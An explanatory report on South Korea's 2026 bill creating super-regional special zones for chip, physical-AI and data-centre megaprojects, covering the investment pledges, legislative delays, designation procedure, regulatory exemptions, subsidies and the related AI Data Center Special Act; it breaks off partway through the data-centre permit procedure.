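# South Korea's planned law on special zones for AI and chip investment

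## The investment plans behind the law, and where the law stands

On 10 August 2026 South Korean President Lee Jae Myung chaired a meeting on a group of very large AI-related investment projects and told officials to start them as soon as possible, partly by deregulating. The government had to "go beyond being speedy and move with the speed of lightning", he said, according to The Korea Times' *Lee urges earliest possible implementation of AI-related investment projects* (2026). He wanted ministries to take the administrative steps in parallel.

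Lee's chief of staff, Kang Hoon-sik, then told reporters that the government planned to pass a law before the end of the year to create special zones for the projects. The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, relaying Korea's Yonhap agency, reported that Kang expected faster permits and environmental impact reviews, earlier power and water supply, and earlier transport, housing and schooling for the workers.

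The planned law is still a bill. Its full title is the Special Act on the Designation and Operation of Super-Regional Strategic Industry Zones for Region-Led Growth ("the zone bill"). It would let several local governments together form a super-regional zone, an area where the state relaxes existing rules and concentrates its financial support and infrastructure. Until October 2026 officials called such an area a "mega special zone", and older news reports use that name. English translations also vary. Jung (2026), in *Ruling party introduces chip cluster bill as union opposes labor exemptions*, uses "super-regional economic zones", while The Korea Herald's *Virtual asset income tax delay* (2026), a list of newly proposed bills, uses "mega-regional strategic industrial special zones". All these names refer to the same proposal, which has two main versions, one with exemptions from labour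 law and one without.

### The three megaprojects

Lee had presented the investment projects on 29 June at Cheong Wa Dae, the presidential office. Lee Jae-yong, chairman of Samsung Electronics, and Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK Group, which includes the memory-chip maker SK hynix, joined him. The government describes three megaprojects, one each for semiconductors, physical AI (AI that acts through machines such as robots and vehicles) and AI data centres (large computing sites that train and run AI models). The projects are meant to turn three provincial regions into hubs of advanced industry, according to *Mega-project plan envisions Korea as 'super-gap' industrial power* (Theresia, 2026), published on the government's website.

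More than half of the money would go to Honam, the southwestern region around the city of Gwangju and the Jeolla provinces. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix have pledged a combined 800 trillion won there, or about $565 billion at the August exchange rate. Each company plans two memory-chip factories ("fabs"), according to 박 (2026), in *메가특구 노동특례 노사정 대화 첫발…주 1~2회 실무협의*, a report for the news site iNews24. The government wants the area to become the country's second chip-making base, after the existing one around Yongin in Gyeonggi Province.

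The site for the fabs is, for now, a military airport. A first review meeting on 6 July chose the Gwangju air base, about 8.2 million square metres of land, without saying when the military would leave or where the power and water would come from. The August meeting supplied dates, which 헤럴드경제 미주판's *메가특구법, 연내 제정·전담 조직 신설…주 52시간 예외 결론 유보* (2026), in the US edition of a Korean business daily, sets out:

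- Lee told the defence ministry to move the base's functions temporarily to other military airports by the middle of 2028, and the government plans to finish the relocation in the second half of that year.
- Electricity is to reach the site from the end of 2028. Besides a new supply line, the plan relies on local renewable power with battery storage, and on more gas-fired and combined heat and power plants.
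- By 2030 the government means to secure 650,000 tonnes of water a day, from recycled sewage and from reservoirs in the region.

These dates cover the land and the utilities. Neither report gives a completion date for the fabs, which are the plan's biggest pledge and one of the slowest to start. On this timetable, none of them could run at full scale before about 2029.

At a briefing in the city of Asan on 2 July, Samsung Group, SK hynix and other companies unveiled plans worth 392 trillion won for Chungcheong, the central provinces just south of greater Seoul, as The Korea Times' *Lee vows to turn Chungcheong region into center of AI-led innovation* (2026) reported. The plans include a fab for high-bandwidth memory (stacked chips that feed data to AI processors) and a packaging plant to enclose finished chips and wire them together. In Yeongnam, the southeast, the focus is on physical AI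 and the space industry.

| Region | Company pledges (trillion won) | Main plans |
|---|---|---|
| Honam (southwest) | 896 | Four memory fabs, which account for 800 trillion won |
| Chungcheong (centre) | 392 | High-bandwidth memory, chip packaging, AI data centres |
| Yeongnam (southeast) | 312 | Physical AI, space industry |
| Total | 1,600 | |

The regional sums come from a tally by the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources, reported in the business daily Etoday (정, 2026, *1600조 투자 풀어줄 법, 150일째 심사 첫발도 못 뗐다*). They add up to 1,600 trillion won, roughly $1.1 trillion, but the government's account of the June briefing gave a total of 1,558 trillion. Companies may have added to their pledges after the briefing (the Chungcheong event came three days later), but that is a guess. The gap is under 3 percent, so "about 1,600 trillion won" fairly describes what the companies have announced.

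정 calls the whole 1,600 trillion won private investment, so the figure is a poor measure of what the state will spend. Public money comes on top of that, to clear the air base, bring in power and water, and fund whatever subsidies and tax relief the zone bill allows. No comparable total for public spending seems to have appeared, so it is hard to say how much the state will spend for each won that companies invest.

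The pledges do not bind the companies the way a contract would, and a plan that depends on an air base moving in 2028 gives them plenty of time to change their minds. Critics accused the government of coercing the conglomerates into the pledges to raise support for Lee before his party's convention in August. Lee called this "an impossible story" and said that Korea was competing with the world and had to think further ahead than others.

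The evidence is better for the other two regions, Chungcheong and Yeongnam. At the August meeting the government said that six companies in Chungcheong would break ground or expand plants within 2026, on projects worth 246 trillion won, and that eight in Yeongnam would do the same on projects worth 107 trillion. These projects have a total value of 353 trillion won, about half of what companies have pledged for the two regions, though actual spending in 2026 will presumably be far smaller. By late November, 정 reported, companies had begun building factories. These projects are starting before any zone exists, which suggests the law matters most for Honam, where both the site and the utilities are missing, and for the later phases elsewhere.

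### Why the sites are in the provinces

About half of South Korea's people live in the capital region (Seoul, Incheon and Gyeonggi Province), and companies and investment are concentrated there too. A central aim of Lee's government is to spread them out. Its wider programme, translated as "Five Mega-Regions and Three Special Self-Governing Provinces" in Financial News' *Ruling Party Launches Mega Growth Special Committee* (2026), assigns each region its own industries. The megaprojects are the programme's largest investments, and the zone bill is meant to provide the legal means. On 10 August Lee said the ultimate goal was to distribute the pillars of growth across the country.

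North Jeolla Province (Jeonbuk), usually considered part of Honam, complained in July that the megaprojects had left it out. Its provincial council announced an eleven-member committee to press the province's claims, according to 김 (2026), in *전북도의회, 3대 메가프로젝트 '전북 패싱' 특위로 대응한다*. At the end of August, the ruling party's leader, Kim Min-seok, broadened the party's description of the programme, saying it also included northern Gyeonggi and the border areas of Gangwon Province, although northern Gyeonggi lies inside the capital region.

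### What a special act is, and how one passes

A special act in Korean law has the same rank as any other statute, and the legislature passes it by the same procedure. But it applies only to a particular place, group or subject, and where it conflicts with a general statute, the special act prevails.

The existing Jeonbuk Special Act applies only to North Jeolla, and lawmakers are now amending it to support an investment by Hyundai Motor Group at Saemangeum, an area of reclaimed land on the province's coast. The amendment contains 31 special provisions, eight of them on AI and data centres (김, 2026, *전북특별법 개정안, 국회 행안위 통과…새만금 '날개'*). One would let companies in the province's investment promotion districts rent or buy public land by private contract, while open bidding would remain the general rule everywhere else. The zone bill would make such exceptions on a much larger scale, with about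 320 relaxations of existing rules for zones in several parts of the country.

The National Assembly has a single chamber of 300 members. A new bill first carries the status "received". The Speaker then refers it to a committee, which puts it on the agenda, hears the sponsors explain it, may hold a public hearing, and votes. The bill then goes to the Legislation and Judiciary Committee, which checks its wording and consistency with other laws, and finally to a vote of the full chamber, the plenary. The Jeonbuk amendment took from April 2026, when a lawmaker introduced it, until 2 December to clear its first committee.

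A minority can delay the plenary vote with a filibuster, speaking without a time limit. Three-fifths of the members can end a filibuster after 24 hours, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean parliament passes bill to extend independent counsel probe* (2026). Lee's ruling Democratic Party of Korea (DPK) leads the chamber and has repeatedly ended filibusters by the main opposition, the conservative People Power Party (PPP), and won the votes that followed. The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes special counsel bill on alleged fabricated indictments* (2026) reported that on 6 November, after a PPP filibuster, the Assembly voted 167 to 1 to pass a bill for a special counsel investigation into allegedly fabricated indictments, several of them against Lee. PPP members boycotted the vote.

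On 9 November, the PPP's members on the Legislation and Judiciary Committee announced a boycott of all its proceedings, including budget reviews, according to The Korea Times' *PPP boycotts judiciary committee proceedings over special counsel bill* (2026). The special counsel bill is unrelated to industrial zones, but the zone bill would have to go through the same committee. The PPP can therefore slow the zone bill down and refuse to share responsibility for it, but it probably cannot stop it if the DPK and its allies vote together.

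### From a July promise to five bills

The idea of a separate law followed the June briefing within days. The main steps since then are these:

- **3 July.** Han Byung-do, then the DPK's acting leader as well as its leader in the Assembly, promised a "mega special zone" act combining regulatory exceptions with a package of support. 뉴스토마토's *한병도 "메가특구 특별법 제정…3대 프로젝트 뒷받침"* (2026) reported that he wanted the party's legislative programme finished by the end of the year. He also meant to review related laws on water management and waterworks.
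- **10 July.** The DPK launched a party committee to support the megaprojects, with Han promising to break down regulation, according to 김 (2026), in *민주, 3대 메가프로젝트 특위 출범...한병도 위원장 "규제 과감히 타파"*.
- **10 August.** The government promised the law within 2026. It also announced a dedicated unit in the presidential office and a council of ministries under the prime minister. It put off a decision on whether the zones would relax the 52-hour limit, South Korea's legal ceiling on the working week.
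- **31 August.** A new party committee for "mega growth", with Kim Min-seok in the chair, held its first meeting. Its senior vice-chair, Lee Kwang-jae, asked for both the law and the budget within the year, as 라 (2026), in *與, '메가성장 특위' 발족…"국가 명운 걸린 중요한 일"*, reported.
- **4 September.** The government and the DPK began joint work on passing the law by the end of the year and left the labour exemptions to a compromise between unions and employers, according to 헤럴드경제 미주판's *당정, ‘메가특구법’ 연내 제정 시동…“노동규제 특례는 사회적 대타협”* (2026).
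- **22 September.** Ministries, employers' associations and the two national union federations, the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions (KCTU) and the Federation of Korean Trade Unions (FKTU), held the first working meeting on those exemptions.
- **20 October.** Park Sang-hyuk, the DPK's lead member on the National Policy Committee, filed the first zone bill. This was the version with the labour exemptions, as 장 (2026), in *與, 노동 특례 담은 ‘초광역특구법안’ 발의*, noted. The party had still been haggling over them the evening before, according to 서울신문's *與, ‘초광역특구법’ 20일 발의 추진…주 52시간 특례 막판 조율* (2026).
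- **21 October.** The version without the exemptions followed. It came from Choi Ki-sang, the DPK's lead member on the committee that covers climate, energy, environment and labour. 권 (2026), in *재계, 초광역특구 규제완화 환영…"신속한 입법 필요"*, confirms the filing of the two versions over the two days.
- **23 October.** Lim Ki-geun, the minister for government policy coordination, told a meeting under Lee that the government aimed to designate one zone in each region in the first half of 2027, according to 이 (2026), in *국조실장 "내년 상반기 전국 권역별 초광역특구 지정"*.
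- **3 November.** The Assembly's House Steering Committee approved a special committee for the bills. The DPK carried the vote and the PPP walked out, as 이데일리's *운영위, 초광역특구 특위 구성…국힘 퇴장* (2026) reported. The plenary confirmed the decision on 5 November.
- **11 November.** 박 (2026), in *"기업엔 특혜 주는데, 주민 지키는 장치 없다" 정당·시민사회, 초광역특구법 일제 비판*, reported that seven parties and 83 civic groups were demanding the bill's withdrawal.

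The governing DPK took the unusual step of filing two versions of its own bill because it wanted a text before the Assembly in October but had no agreement on labour law, either with the unions or within the party. Filing both let it start the parliamentary process and leave the choice for later. The plan is to review the two versions together and merge them into a final draft (박, 2026, *경제6단체 "노동특례 빠진 초광역특구법, 매우 유감"*).

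The party's leaders gave different impressions of how urgent that final draft was. According to Jung's report, Han said on 20 October, "We will not set a deadline", and promised enough time for deliberation and debate. The next morning Kim Min-seok called the bill the party's top legislative priority for the current session and urged the opposition to take part, according to *김민석 "초광역특구법, 최우선 입법과제 추진"* (라, 2026). Both statements can be sincere, but they are difficult to carry out together with the labour question still open and only weeks of the session left.

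### Where the bill stands in December

As of early December 2026, the National Assembly has not passed any version of the zone bill, and no committee is known to have begun reviewing it. By 26 November there were five bills: Park's, three from other DPK members (including Choi) and one from the smaller Rebuilding Korea Party. 정 found that the Assembly's public database listed all five as "received", the stage before referral to a committee. No committee had put them on its agenda, heard from the sponsors or held a hearing.

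The special committee was supposed to speed this up by settling the disputed points in one place, because the bills touch the work of at least three standing committees (national policy, industry, and climate and labour). The DPK has ten of the 18 seats, enough for a majority on its own. The PPP has six, and the other two are for members outside the main parliamentary groups. But the PPP holds that the bills belong in the ordinary standing committees. It had not named its six members by late November, so the committee was still incomplete three weeks after the plenary created it.

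Judging by the dates, the opposition was not the main cause of the delay. For the first 113 of the 150 days between the June briefing and 정's count on 26 November, there was no bill to obstruct, because the government and the DPK were still working out their own position, above all on the labour exemptions. The PPP's refusal to name members accounts for about three weeks at the end.

In October the government was still aiming to pass the law in the Assembly's regular session, according to *초광역특구에 규제특례 320개…로봇·자율차·바이오 규제 푼다* (김, 2026). That session opens on 1 September and can last at most 100 days, so in 2026 it ends on 9 December. The DPK has enough seats that the Assembly could still pass the law in an extraordinary session before the end of the year, but lawmakers would have only about three weeks to staff the committee, merge five texts, decide on the labour exemptions, and get the result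 through the Legislation and Judiciary Committee and the plenary. The Jeonbuk amendment, a far narrower measure, took more than seven months to clear its first committee.

The zones themselves are due later. Since October, the official target has been to designate one in each region in the first half of 2027. The August reports by Anadolu Ajansı and 헤럴드경제 미주판 mentioned a promise of a law within 2026 but gave no date for a first zone. Officials say they are not waiting for the vote. Son Dong-gyun, who heads regulatory coordination in the same office as Lim, said at the 23 October meeting or the day before that his staff were already preparing the enforcement decree and consulting local governments and companies. That work can shorten the time between the law and the first zone, but the government cannot designate a zone until the law is in place. Each month the bill stays at "received" leaves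 one month less of the six-month target period.

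## How a special zone would be created and what it would change

The plan for the zones predates the investments that now depend on it. The idea of "mega special zones" dates from February 2026, when the Regulatory Rationalization Committee began its work, according to *300개 넘는 규제 특례 담은 초광역특구법이 초래할 재앙* (가원, 2026), a column by a human rights activist who opposes the bill. Lee chairs the committee, which reviews rules that businesses find burdensome. *李정부의 '메가특구' 성공하려면* (2026), by the business professor 이병헌, already described the plan's main parts on 14 June, two weeks before the companies announced their pledges. The government announced the act itself at the 29 June briefing, according to Asia Business Daily's *Mega Special Zone Special Act to Be Enacted Within the Year*. The chip factories in Honam made the law urgent, but its design covers any industry that a region has chosen.

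The zones would follow the regions in Lee's regional programme. *기업이 달려오고 인재가 모여드는 5극3특 성장엔진* (안, 2026) lists the programme's five super-regions as the capital region, the centre, the southwest, the southeast, and Daegu with North Gyeongsang. The three special self-governing provinces are Gangwon, North Jeolla and Jeju. In August the government named 25 "growth engines", the industries in which these regions are to specialise. If the official target of one zone in each region covers all eight, there would be eight zones by the middle of 2027, including one in the capital region. A zone there would fit poorly with the law's purpose, so officials may have a smaller number in mind.

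### From a plan to a designated zone

The government described the procedure at its briefing for the committee's meeting of 23 October, which 김 reported for iNews24. Details of the bill's articles come from the People's Health Institute (2026), in *'지방주도' 초광역특구법? 진짜 열쇠는 중앙정부와 기업이 쥐고 있다*. The institute is a research group that thinks the bill leaves the regions too little power, but its account of who decides what is specific and fits the government's own. The steps are these:

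1. Local governments and companies draw up a zone plan, including the exemptions they want, and the head of the local government applies. A company that intends to invest can propose a plan of its own, and the applicant must accept it unless there is a special reason not to. Residents can give their opinions at a public hearing.
2. The Regulatory Rationalization Committee reviews the exemptions.
3. The Local Era Committee (지방시대위원회), a body on regional development that reports directly to the president, reviews the whole plan.
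4. The prime minister approves it.
5. The minister of trade, industry and resources designates the zone.

Once a region submits its plan, the central government makes every decision on it. The industry minister also evaluates the zones and can revoke them. Governors and mayors can set aside certain provisions on site and order a project to stop, but only the industry minister can suspend or cancel an exemption. A governor who believes that a relaxed rule is harming a town could therefore halt the project but could not restore the original rule. The city or county where a factory stands has an even smaller role, issuing permits on site or receiving notice that a zone exists.

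Companies seem content with the regions' limited power. In a July survey by the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' association, 35.3 percent of firms wanted a joint public-private body to run the zones, 30.8 percent preferred the central government, and only 14.5 percent chose the provincial governments. Lim and Lee, in *Toward Regulatory Decentralization*, find that existing regional exemption schemes also guarantee local participation in form only, while the central government keeps the real authority. They propose transferring the power to grant exemptions to the regions in three stages. Although the zone bill has "region-led" in its title, it does not appear to reach even the first stage, because a region can ask for an exemption but not grant one.

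The procedure is also longer than the one for regulation-free zones, the existing type that most resembles the new one. A super-regional zone needs two committee reviews, the prime minister's approval and then the minister's decision. For regulation-free zones, where companies test new technology under relaxed rules, a panel at the Ministry of SMEs and Startups picks the candidates and a zone committee makes the final choice. The panel shortlisted South Gyeongsang, North Gyeongsang, Ulsan and North Jeolla at the beginning of June 2026, and the final decision was due by the end of the month, according to 메트로신문's *경남등 4곳 규제자유특구 지정 추진…글로벌 특구 3곳도* (2026).

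The committee that reviews exemptions could become a bottleneck. It held its first full meeting on 15 April and its second on 23 October. At that pace, it could meet the early 2027 target only by considering all the regions' plans in one batch or leaving most of the work to smaller groups. The president chairs the committee, which probably helps, since few ministries will hold up a plan he wants.

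An August proposal called for a chief operating officer appointed by the president. Neither 김's account of the October briefing nor the institute's reading of the bill mentions such a post, and the powers one would expect it to hold (designation, evaluation and revocation) all belong to the industry minister. This suggests, but does not prove, that the post is not in the bill. Lee could still appoint someone in his own office to coordinate the projects without writing the job into this law.

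### The menu of exemptions

The bill relies mainly on a list of about 320 exemptions. Officials call it a menu because companies and local governments pick the items that suit them. A company would not have to identify an obstructive rule and persuade a ministry to waive it, because the Assembly would already have approved each exemption in principle. The only remaining question would be whether the exemption belongs in that zone's plan.

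Some items apply to all zones, including deemed permits, a shorter environmental impact assessment, looser limits on building density, and homes reserved for employees. Others apply only to particular industries. 박 reported that the list covers building, land use, the improvement of farming and fishing villages, industrial siting, transport, education, medicine and housing. It also includes the labour exemptions, which appear only in Park Sang-hyuk's version.

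A few provisions of the bill have little to do with any particular place. 장필수 (2026), in *그땐 틀리고 지금은 맞는다?… 이제 시작인 메가특구 논쟁*, describes two that concern holding companies, the firms at the top of many Korean business groups. A holding company owns subsidiaries, which own "grandchild" companies. A grandchild company must currently own all the shares in any "great-grandchild" company below it. The bill would lower that to 50 percent, so an outside investor could provide half the money for a new factory company. It would also let holding companies enter financial leasing, which rules separating industry and finance now prohibit. A group company could then buy expensive equipment and rent it to the chip maker.

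가원 also says the bill would let companies withhold the names of hazardous chemicals as trade secrets. The Progressive Party's floor leader made the same charge at a press conference on 10 November. Both oppose the bill, and neither identified the relevant article of the bill or its conditions, so it is unclear how far the exemption would go.

Companies and provincial governments apply for exemptions from the menu, and the Regulatory Rationalization Committee reviews them during designation. The government has given no expiry date for the exemptions. Presumably they last as long as the zone does, which would make the menu the longest-lasting of the bill's measures. Most of the limits apply after designation. Companies must carry liability insurance and take measures against risks, the minister can suspend an exemption, and serious harm is a ground for revoking the zone. The main check before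 designation is the review by the committee, which is chaired by the president, who wants the zones.

### Deemed permits, building density and housing

A deemed permit is one that the law treats as granted once a main approval is given. The clearest example in the bill concerns a new kind of site for renewable energy, where companies in a zone would use power generated nearby. Suppose a developer plans such a site on the coast. Ordinarily the developer would need separate permissions for:

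- activity in a protected wetland
- facilities that pollute the air, discharge into water, or cause noise and vibration
- digging out soil, stone and gravel
- occupying or reclaiming public waters.

Under the bill, approval of the site's implementation plan would count as all of them, according to the institute. The developer would still need an environmental impact assessment, but a shorter one.

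Under South Korea's Framework Act on Administration, the general statute on how public bodies make decisions, the approving authority must still consult every agency whose permit it is replacing. Those agencies have 20 days to respond, and silence counts as agreement. They may not agree to anything their own laws forbid. But hearings and expert reviews attached to the separate permits are no longer required unless a statute expressly keeps them. If the zone bill follows this general rule, the standards for wetlands or discharge pipes would stay the same, but developers would file fewer applications and not have to wait for a separate decision on each permit. The public would have fewer chances to object, and specialist officials would have 20 days to review files that might otherwise have taken months.

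Deemed permits are common in Korean law, and approval to set up an ordinary factory already counts as several other permits. The bill would extend this to more permits. *Race to Develop Semiconductor and Military Airfield Projects* (Kong and Hwang, 2026) reported that an August draft also provided for handling the permits for power facilities together. That would matter in Honam, where the factories need new power lines and power plants before they can run.

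The government has promised to relax the limits on two measures of building density for industrial facilities, but it gave no new ceilings at the October briefing. The coverage ratio is the share of a plot that buildings occupy at ground level, and the floor area ratio is the total floor space on all storeys divided by the plot's area. In industrial areas, the national land-planning law caps these at 70 and 400 percent, and local ordinances can set lower limits. Under the national caps, a plot of 100,000 square metres can hold buildings with a footprint of up to 70,000 square metres and a total floor space of up to 400,000. If a zone raised the floor area cap to, for example, 500 percent, the owner could add 100,000 square metres of floor space without buying land.

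The housing rule also gives few numbers. Buyers of new flats in South Korea usually have to compete through a national subscription system, with a share set aside for which certain groups can apply. The bill would let employees of companies in a zone buy homes through a special sale of this kind. The size of their share, how long they must have worked there and whether they could resell quickly will determine whether the rule attracts engineers to Gwangju or mostly gives them a profit. The bill does contain a clause against property speculation.

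### Suspending a rule that is not on the menu

The bill also adds what officials call a "demand-responsive" suspension for rules that its list doesn't cover. A company could ask for relief from such a rule, and after a quick review the government would lift or ease it for a fixed period. 김 reported that South Korea would be introducing this kind of suspension for the first time.

The requested suspension is potentially the bill's most far-reaching power. Lawmakers can read all 320 items on the menu and strike out the ones they dislike, but a vote for the requested suspension authorises the government to switch off rules that nobody has yet named. How much this matters depends on how long a suspension could last, whether a company could renew it, and which rules could not be suspended, none of which officials have specified in public. Suspending a labelling rule for six months would be harmless,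 but a suspension of a toxic gas rule that a company could renew indefinitely would amount to a new exemption that the Assembly never saw.

The Regulatory Rationalization Committee would be the natural body to decide, since it reviews the other exemptions, but the October briefing left this open too. Some of the answers may come only in the enforcement decree, which the government writes itself. The safeguards for menu items, such as insurance and the minister's power to cancel, presumably also cover suspensions.

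### A faster sandbox

A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited trial of a new product or service under relaxed rules. South Korea has run sandboxes since 2019, and the bill would bring their three existing tools into the zones, according to *'주 52시간 예외' 결정 못한 與…"시점 못박지 않고 숙의"* (김형구, 2026). Through a rapid confirmation, a company asks whether any rule applies to its product. A demonstration exemption lets it test a product that existing rules forbid or do not fit. A temporary permit lets it sell a product before the proper rules exist.

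The company applies in each case, and a government panel decides on exemptions and temporary permits. Trials have typically lasted up to two years and could be extended. Officials promise a shorter review and a more flexible trial period in the zones, and 이병헌 adds that companies could test over a larger area. In July the party was speaking of a much longer trial period, according to 김윤호 and 성석우 (2026), in *반도체 추가세수로 기금 신설…메가프로젝트 재원으로 쓴다*. "Flexible" may be a weaker wording of the same promise, and officials have not since given a number of years.

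The larger area could be worth more to companies than the extra time. Testing a delivery robot or a driverless lorry in one district shows little about how it would perform on a route between two cities, and a zone covering several local governments would allow the longer test. The sandbox covers only trials, so a company cannot use it to get a taller building or a cheaper discharge permit. The menu and the requested suspension would cover those requests.

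### How many of the exemptions are new

The government says the 320 exemptions are the most that any single Korean law has contained. At the October briefing, reporters asked how many of them did not already exist in other zones. Son Dong-gyun, the official in charge of regulatory coordination, admitted that his office had not counted the overlap. He described the list as mostly new, with some additions to existing exemptions, but said it was better understood as everything the ministries were able to give than as something new. 김 concluded that the bill largely gathers into one law the exemptions that now apply in separate zones run by different ministries.

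These descriptions do not fit together well. A list can be mostly new or mostly a collection of what exists, and without a count nobody outside the government can tell which. The overlap could be considerable, because South Korea already has well over a hundred zones of three main types. The numbers below are from 이병헌's column:

| Zone type | Purpose | Number in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development zones | Research clusters, beginning with Daedeok in 1973 | 19 |
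| Regulation-free zones | Trials of new technology | More than 40 |
| Opportunity development zones | Private investment in the provinces | 55 |

These zones offer a company one kind of help at a time, and several ministries run them. A super-regional zone would combine trials, permanent exemptions, money and housing under one designation, and would cross provincial borders. Crossing borders is less distinctive than it was, because around the start of September 2026 the government designated its first two regulation-free zones that link several regions, according to 법무법인 세종 (2026), a law firm's weekly digest. The two zones cover smart farming and self-navigating ships, among other things, and together received 12 exemptions.

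The 12 are exemptions that the government granted for particular projects, while the 320 are items a zone could choose from, so the two figures are not directly comparable. A zone for robots, for example, would not need relaxed rules on medicine and may end up with a few dozen items. A fairer comparison will be possible when the first zone publishes its plan.

The bill's procedures have precedents too. The law on regional special economic zones, which the Ministry of SMEs and Startups (2018) administers, already has articles on proposing a zone plan and hearing residents. The zone bill goes further, because it would require governors to accept a company's proposal unless there is a special reason to refuse.

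### One factory, from application to operation

A company that makes AI-controlled robots might want to build a plant in the southeast and have its own robots do much of the assembly. No such case exists yet, so parts of what follows are a guess at how the known provisions would apply.

A company first proposes a zone plan to the provincial government, listing the measures it wants from those the law offers, such as deemed permits, a higher floor area ratio and homes for its engineers. The province can hardly refuse. It holds a hearing and applies for designation, and the plan then goes through the two committees, the prime minister and the industry minister. A company building on an ordinary industrial estate skips these steps. Designation is worthwhile only if the later savings outweigh this extra work, which is likely for a big plant with several phases and doubtful for a small one. Companies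 that arrive after designation have an easier process, but they may need to have the plan amended if they want an exemption it doesn't include.

Construction is where most of the steps vanish. The company submits one implementation plan and, if the deemed permits for factories resemble those for renewable energy sites, receives its emission, noise and earth-moving permits along with the approval. It can put more floor space on the same land. The environmental assessment remains, on a shorter schedule. So do the purchase of the land and the connection to power and water, which no exemption can supply. (Chip plants would also have a fast track for their industrial parks, but that is a separate amendment, and so are the rules for AI data centres.)

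The zone matters less for robots than one might expect. Korean safety rules generally require a fence between an industrial robot and the people around it, which is awkward for mobile robots. The government plans to set out when a mobile robot can operate without a fence in a guideline due in the first quarter of 2027. A safety guide for humanoid robots is due before the end of 2026, and officials are preparing a certification scheme for outdoor robots without wheels, such as four-legged ones. None of these measures is part of the zone bill. As 김 noted, many of the reforms announced on 23 October are also guidelines and ministry notices. If they apply nationwide, as they seem to, a robot maker in Seoul will get the same relief as one in the zone.

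Suppose next that the company wants its robots to carry parts across a public road to a warehouse, but a traffic rule appears to prohibit this. The company can first request a rapid confirmation of whether the rule applies to robots. If it does, the company can run the crossing as a sandbox trial and collect safety data. If the technology is already proven and the rule is the only obstacle, it can instead request a suspension of the rule. Both permissions are temporary, so to run the crossing as a permanent business, the company needs the government to change the rule before its permission expires.

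Once the plant is running, most of the ordinary law still applies. The company must give its workers the same protection against accidents, and unless the Assembly adopts Park's version, the 52-hour weekly limit applies to all of them, including researchers. The company must also hold liability insurance. If a robot injures a passer-by, the governor can order the work to stop, and the industry minister can withdraw the exemption that allowed it. In extreme cases, the minister can revoke the zone's designation. Investors will surely ask what would then happen to a building taller than the normal rules allow, but officials have not answered this publicly.

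### Subsidies, funds and tax relief

Relaxing rules costs the treasury little, but the bill also contains about 40 support measures that cost more. The government has so far named the types of support but not the amounts.

The main new incentive is a special subsidy for the growth engines, which 이병헌 describes as a payment to companies that invest in a zone's new industries. Its size and the share of a project it can cover will determine whether it changes where companies invest or rewards them for what they would have done anyway. A subsidy that could transform a parts supplier would make little difference to Samsung Electronics or SK hynix, given the size of their pledges.

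Zones would also receive investment from the National Growth Fund, a state-backed fund for strategic industries that the government launched in December 2025 with a five-year target of 150 trillion won. The fund would help pay for large facilities, while a separate regional growth fund backs start-ups. Companies in the zones would also get better terms on state loans and credit guarantees. Most of this money has to be repaid or earn a return, so the state would give away less than the fund invests in a zone.

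Companies that move to the provinces can already pay less corporate tax. In June the plan was to increase that relief in proportion to a company's investment, hiring and research spending. In July the DPK was also considering help with the income tax on employees' wages, which would make it easier to recruit people from Seoul. The October bill provides for reductions in taxes and various charges. But South Korea keeps most national tax breaks in one statute, the Restriction of Special Taxation Act, so the relief will probably need a matching amendment there before any company can rely on it.

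Some of the money is to come from a "future response fund", which Kang Hoon-sik, Lee's chief of staff, announced on 5 July. Extra tax revenue from the semiconductor boom would finance it. Many in politics had expected a supplementary budget instead, but a fund can hold money over several years, which suits projects that will run into the 2030s. The megaprojects would have to share the fund with housing, jobs and start-up support for people in their twenties and thirties, and its income would depend on an industry prone to slumps. If chip prices fell, the fund would shrink just as companies became more inclined to postpone their factories.

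Local governments also worry about whether they would receive any new money. The government promises them larger block grants and a new "super-regional" account in the national budget. The institute points out that such grants give a region no new freedom if the finance ministry has only moved the money from existing transfers. It raises the same doubt about a recent special account for regional health care. A province cannot know whether the zone would add to its income until the budget lines are public.

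Park's version does not include cheaper electricity, which the party had promised in July. Responsibility for the bill moved from the Assembly's industry committee to its National Policy Committee because deregulation was its core, and some of industry's requests were dropped in the process. Jeong Jin-wook, a DPK member of the industry committee, said in October that he would put them into his own bill, 김형구 reported. His bill would cut electricity bills in the zones by up to 50 percent. It would also let companies buy power directly from gas-fired plants that produce both heat and electricity. The law now allows such contracts only with renewable generators. Chip factories need large amounts of steam as well as power, so these two clauses might be worth more to Samsung and SK hynix than many of the 320 exemptions.

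## AI data centres and the separate law on them

Of the three megaprojects, the data centres depend least on the zone bill, because much of what their developers wanted is already law. On 7 May 2026, more than seven weeks before Lee presented the megaprojects, lawmakers passed the AI Data Center Special Act ("the data centre act"), which takes effect on 10 March 2027. It merges six bills, four from the ruling party and two from the opposition, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. The first proposal dates from May 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *AIDC Special Act Passes National Assembly... Introduction of Approval Timeout System*, so the law took a year to pass even with support from both sides.

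The act leaves most of its numbers to an enforcement decree. The Ministry of Science and ICT ("the science ministry") published a draft of the decree on 20 November and is taking comments until 30 December. *비수도권 50MW 이하 AIDC 전력평가 면제...지원 기준 구체화* (박, 2026) covers the draft article by article. The draft rules described below could still change before March.

To qualify for the act's benefits, a centre needs AI accelerators (the processors that train and run AI models) and the power and cooling equipment to support them. Under the draft, the accelerator racks must either draw at least 250 kilowatts and make up at least half of the computing load, or draw at least 5 megawatts (MW). The building must also be designed to use no more than 1.5 times as much power in total as its computing equipment uses. A few racks of the newest accelerators can draw 250 kilowatts, so the minimum size is easy to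 meet.

Co-location centres, which rent out space, power and cooling for other firms' servers, also qualify, but the decree can't solve their tax problem. An SK Telecom executive complained at a forum in July that tax law treats co-location as leasing and so denies it the investment tax credit (안, 2026, *AI 데이터센터 키우려면…산업계 "세액공제 늘리고 인허가 빨라져야"*).

### One application and a time-out rule

Developers have had to take each permit to a different agency. The data centre act lets them send a single application to the science ministry instead. It covers the building permit, the consultation on a site's energy use plan and the grid impact assessment, among others. The draft decree sets out the order of events:

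1. The science ministry has 7 days to send the documents to the agencies concerned.
2. The agencies have 10 days to reply, mainly on whether anything is missing. If an agency doesn't reply, the ministry can carry on with the documents it has.
3. Within 30 days the ministry reviews the application and puts it to the National AI Strategy Committee, a presidential body.
4. Once the committee has approved the application, each agency starts its own permit procedure, with the review period that its own law prescribes.
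5. If the agency has not refused the permit by the end of that period, the permit counts as granted the next day.

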